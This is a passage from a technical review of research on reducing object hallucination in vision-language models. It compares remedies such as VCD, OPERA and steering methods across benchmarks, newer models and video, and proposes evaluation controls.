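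A longer caption doesn't necessarily mention more of the objects in an image. With AFTER applied, LLaVA-NeXT's captions grew from 173 to 216 tokens on average but mentioned fewer real objects.

Some of the comparisons are slightly uneven. The unmodified models used greedy decoding, while AGLA's code samples words at random by default, which may explain its poor result on LLaVA-1.5. AFTER used AMBER data to choose its attention heads and train a small network, so CHAIR is the fairer test for it. The researchers also kept each method's default settings instead of tuning them for each model.

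*Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) acknowledges a trade-off in reducing hallucinations: "nearly all methods inevitably reduce recall". However, its own method raised recall on InstructBLIP, and Intermediate Representation Injection kept recall and caption length steady in its developers' tests.

### When the measures disagree

In its developers' tests, VISTA, which computes a new steering vector for each image, more than halved the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained an invented object. In a POPE-style test in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026), it raised the same model's accuracy only from 81.5 to 81.8 per cent. OPERA scored 81.6, Nullu 81.2 and VCD 80.6. The unmodified model's precision was already 98.4 per cent, which implies that it wrongly accepted only about 1 per cent of the absent objects. The remedies therefore had almost no invented objects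 to remove, so the test gives little evidence of how well they work on captions.

POPE leaves little room for improvement in newer models too. In *See Different, Think Better* (2025), Qwen2-VL started at 90.7 per cent on the random questions and 87.3 on the adversarial ones. Fine-tuning to reduce hallucination changed these scores by +0.4 and −0.3 points, but raised the model's overall score on another benchmark by 14.4 points.

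CHAIR also agrees poorly with people who check for more than objects. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had human annotators mark invented objects along with wrong counts, attributes, relations and text. On 50 images per model, the correlation between CHAIR's per-mention score and the number of human-marked errors ranged from −0.32 to 0.04 across four models. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing a rate with a count. Using CHAIR's count of invented objects instead raised the correlation to 0.32 for LLaVA-1.5, but it was still −0.24 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers' own measure correlated better with the human-marked errors, but still weakly, at 0.22 to 0.33.

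### Perception, reasoning and conversation

Fazli and colleagues also ran their six methods on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that models can't easily answer from the text alone. It has 250 questions in each of six categories, including fine-grained perception, logical reasoning and mathematics. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model. Across all 18, it fell by an average of 1.5 points, or about four questions. The largest loss was 6 points, for AGLA on LLaVA-NeXT.

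No method raised average accuracy on more than one of the three models, and CAAC raised it on none. The largest gain was 1.8 points, with AGLA on InstructBLIP, and the largest loss was 3.7 points, with CEI on the same model. Accuracy in individual categories rose in some cases and fell in others. With AGLA, for example, LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.4 points in mathematics and lost 10.4 in science and technology.

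This is good evidence that the remedies don't reliably improve other abilities, but weaker evidence that they damage them. The unmodified models scored only 32 to 34 per cent, and guessing would give 25 per cent, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Differences of a point or so could easily be chance. There is no obvious reason why a remedy for invented objects should improve mathematics.

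The study covers only models with 7 billion parameters, all with language models derived from Vicuna. It doesn't test training methods, video, or errors about attributes and relations. There is separate evidence that PAI helps much less with errors about relations than with errors about objects.

Conversation is closer to how people use these models. Li and colleagues built CEDI, in which GPT-4o plays a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant, and asks a series of questions about one picture. Some questions are about plausible but absent objects, and others contain a false assumption, such as "What is the man using to eat the cake?" when there is no man.

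In a comparison of four remedies with their base models on 200 images, only RLAIF-V, which trains LLaVA-1.5 on feedback from another model, consistently reduced hallucination. OPERA on LLaVA-1.5, REVERSE on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Sentinel on Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than the unmodified models, or did worse. Yet Sentinel, the method of Peng and colleagues, had nearly eliminated invented objects from LLaVA-1.5's captions.

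OPERA did even worse in the human annotations. In short captions, annotators found an error in 18.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's sentences without OPERA and in 44.7 per cent with it. In the conversations, the figures were 38.3 and 48.9 per cent. OPERA had already failed to beat greedy decoding in several caption tests, but it did much worse here, so another group should repeat the comparison.

Conversation also adds errors. When models could read their earlier answers, the share of object mentions that were wrong rose from about 26 per cent at the start to between 30 and 32 per cent within the first third of the conversation. Without that history, it stayed between 21 and 25 per cent after the opening turns. Testing a remedy only on single captions doesn't show whether it prevents these added errors.

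### From LLaVA-1.5 to newer models

The proposed causes have had very different amounts of testing on newer models:

| Proposed cause | Main evidence from older designs | Evidence from newer designs |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost in the projector | LLaVA, Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL, where the loss looks different |
| Language prior overrides the image | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL, on pictures that break a rule |
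| Falling attention to the image | LLaVA-1.5 and other captioning models | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, mostly on questions rather than captions |
| Attention sinks in the image | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, where most seem harmless |
| Summary tokens | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Shikra | Little or none |
| Heads that add invented objects to captions | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Little or none |
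| Layers that produce false "yes" answers | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3 and Llama 3.2 Vision |
| Snowballing within one caption | LLaVA-1.5 | Little or none |

The explanations for errors in long captions have the least support from newer models. There is also little evidence from cross-attention models. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 Vision, which was tested with yes/no questions. A finding from one design may not hold in another, since the attention heads responsible for answers from memory shift attention to text in Qwen2.5-VL but not in PaliGemma.

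Researchers keep using old models partly because it makes new methods comparable with earlier ones. *V-ITI* (December 2025) used LLaVA-1.5 and the original Qwen-VL for its comparisons with other methods. Chen and colleagues' contrastive decoding benchmark, CONCOR (November 2026), covers only LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Huang and colleagues did test SHIELD on three newer Qwen models, including Qwen3-VL, but only with adversarial POPE questions.

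Some developers have tried their methods on the captions of newer models. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a steering method tested with greedy decoding on four of them. Wu and colleagues tested REVIS on Qwen3-VL. *HII-DPO* (2026) instead trains models to avoid hallucination, using images built to provoke it. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object:

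| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic steering | Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| Dynamic steering | InternVL3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Dynamic steering | Mantis | 44.6 | 34.8 |
| Dynamic steering | Idefics3 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
| REVIS, up to 128 tokens | Qwen3-VL | 17 | 14 |
| REVIS, up to 512 tokens | Qwen3-VL | 45 | 43 |
| *HII-DPO* (training) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| *HII-DPO* (training) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.0 | 2.8 |

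Steering often reduced the number of captions with errors by a third or more on LLaVA-1.5, but by less than a fifth on the other models except Mantis. If REVIS's test again used 100 images, its gains amount to three captions in one case and two in the other. Attention edits may carry over better, since the segmentation method of Song and colleagues cut the share of captions with errors by about 30 per cent on both Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, though this result also comes from the method's own developers.

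Training had a much larger effect, though Qwen2.5-VL's score on MM-Vet, the test of general skills, fell slightly, from 72.0 to 69.8. The comparison doesn't include the share of real objects mentioned, so some of the gain may again come from mentioning fewer objects.

Scores before any remedy is applied differ between papers by more than most remedies improve them. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-VL started at 47.4 per cent in the steering test and at 22.8 per cent in the tests by Bendre and colleagues. Published starting scores for Qwen3-VL range from 17 to 45 per cent. Differences in prompts, length limits and model sizes probably explain much of this variation, so comparing scores after a remedy across papers is close to meaningless.

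Tests by people other than a method's developers are rarer and less favourable. Contrastive decoding performed worse than greedy decoding on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. In the REVIS team's tests, VTI sharply lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score, although the team had an interest in VTI, a rival method, doing badly.

Hallucination doesn't change predictably with model size either. In CEDI's conversations, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated about as much or slightly less as they grew, while Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated substantially more and peaked at 32 billion parameters. DO-Bench and POPEv2 also found mixed results on size. The effect of a remedy can depend on size too. On CONCOR's multiple-choice questions, SID's contrast favoured the real object 74.7 per cent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 97.0 per cent of the time in the 13-billion version.

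### Video and reasoning models

Developers have mostly redesigned the remedies for video. A video model can invent an event or get the order of events wrong, and adding noise to a single picture doesn't isolate those errors. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) describes several ways to build the degraded run. One drops frames, another combines predictions from the video played forwards and backwards, and a third learns which objects and frames to mask for each question. Its own method alters the hidden states of the video tokens.

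*VADER* (2026) does the same for attention edits. It chooses the layers and the strength of the edit separately for each long video, and builds its degraded run by suppressing the most responsive image tokens in every frame. These choices are sensible, but they mean that success on video doesn't confirm that the image version of a method works. Cao and colleagues come closer to a direct test by evaluating one decoding method on both image benchmarks and VideoHallucer, a video benchmark.

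Researchers have also looked for new remedies for reasoning models. The method in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* intervenes only where the reasoning drifts into loose association. Combining it with existing remedies improves their results, so some of those remedies seem to work on reasoning models, though not well enough by themselves. *Seeing Through the Chain* proposes training that shortens the reasoning and then teaches the model to prefer grounded answers.

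### The models people use now

The most widely used vision-language models are commercial, and the available 2026 figures for them don't measure the share of captions with an invented object, so those figures can't be compared with the 47 to 50 per cent typical of LLaVA-1.5.

In CEDI, Li and colleagues scored how far a model's statements differed from an annotated map of the scene, counting both false and missing details, so lower scores are better. On COCO images, GPT-4o scored 60.5, GPT-5.4 mini 80.6, LLaVA-1.5-7B 91.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 130.8. GPT-5.4 mini is newer than GPT-4o and mentioned slightly more of the annotated objects, but its overall score was worse. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also asked the questions.

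On the image part of Google's factual accuracy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.1 per cent, GPT-5 44.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 39.2, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. These scores are low, but a wrong answer needn't involve an invented object. *Fine Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) is closer to the subject. It tested 29 models on the presence, number, appearance and position of objects across several images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed, in different ways.

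The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a test that asked models 200 visual questions without supplying a picture. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models in the test confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions that are common in evaluations, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. The questions imply that there is a picture, so the test may partly measure failure to challenge the user. It doesn't show how often the models invent things when they have a picture. On DO-Bench, which supplies pictures, commercial models did much better than open ones.

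The developers of all these models have since released newer ones, so even the 2026 figures are partly out of date. They also don't publish the weights, so outsiders can't train probes on the hidden states, ablate heads or edit attention to check whether any of the proposed causes applies. Outsiders can still change the picture or the wording and compare the answers, as the tests with two-headed dogs and closer crops did. Such tests can show that a commercial model follows its prior, but not which part of the model is responsible.

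### What a new remedy should have to pass

Each of these controls addresses a different way in which a remedy can appear to work:

| Control | What it rules out | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding without the remedy | Gains from less randomness | On Qwen2.5-VL, VCD beat random sampling but lost to greedy decoding |
| Captions of the same length | Gains from stopping earlier | VTI shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by about a fifth in one test |
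| Share of real objects mentioned | Gains from naming less | CEI lowered it from 79.6% to 68.6% on LLaVA-1.5 |
| A structureless change of similar size | Gains that any disturbance would bring | Random noise did better than VCD's contrast in LLaVA-1.5's captions |
| A model not used in development | Gains that depend on one model | Retraining the output layer barely changed Qwen2-VL's captions |

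Giving two systems the same token limit does not ensure that their captions are the same length. When Sandhu and colleagues capped captions at 64 tokens, the unmodified model wrote 49.5 words on average and their method wrote 27.9. A better comparison would cut each of the unmodified model's captions to the length of their method's caption for the same image. Sandhu and colleagues say the most important control missing from their study is a comparison matched for length, with human judges of quality.

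The form of the structureless control depends on the remedy. Bendre and colleagues recommend this control and the greedy baseline for all methods that act while the model writes. In their test, they replaced the contrast with random numbers. For a steering vector, the equivalent is a random vector of the same length at the same layers. For an edit to selected heads, it is the same edit to random heads in the same layers, which Sandhu and colleagues used.

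Yes/no tests need one more check, because a shift towards "yes" can look like better perception. Chen and colleagues report how often LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" when asked about present and absent objects. SID raised the rate for present objects from 74.4 to 78.3 per cent, but also raised the rate for absent objects from 8.1 to 8.9 per cent. AvisC raised the rate for present objects to 76.0 per cent and lowered the rate for absent objects to 7.0 per cent. SID had the higher overall accuracy, 84.7 against 84.5 per cent, but only AvisC improved on both kinds of question.

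The two rates can also be used to estimate how well a model tells present objects from absent ones, regardless of its bias towards "yes". The usual measure, $d'$, is 2.05 for the unmodified model, 2.13 with SID, 2.18 with AvisC and 1.99 with VCD. SID's gain is therefore not all bias, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but VCD made the model slightly worse at telling present objects from absent ones.

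Testing on an unseen model is the hardest control to run fairly. PAI, for example, needs a different strength for each model and stops working if the strength is slightly too high or too low, so reusing LLaVA-1.5's setting on another model could make a sound method fail. Developers should instead fix the tuning procedure in advance, run it on a small set of the new model's captions, and report the result on other images.
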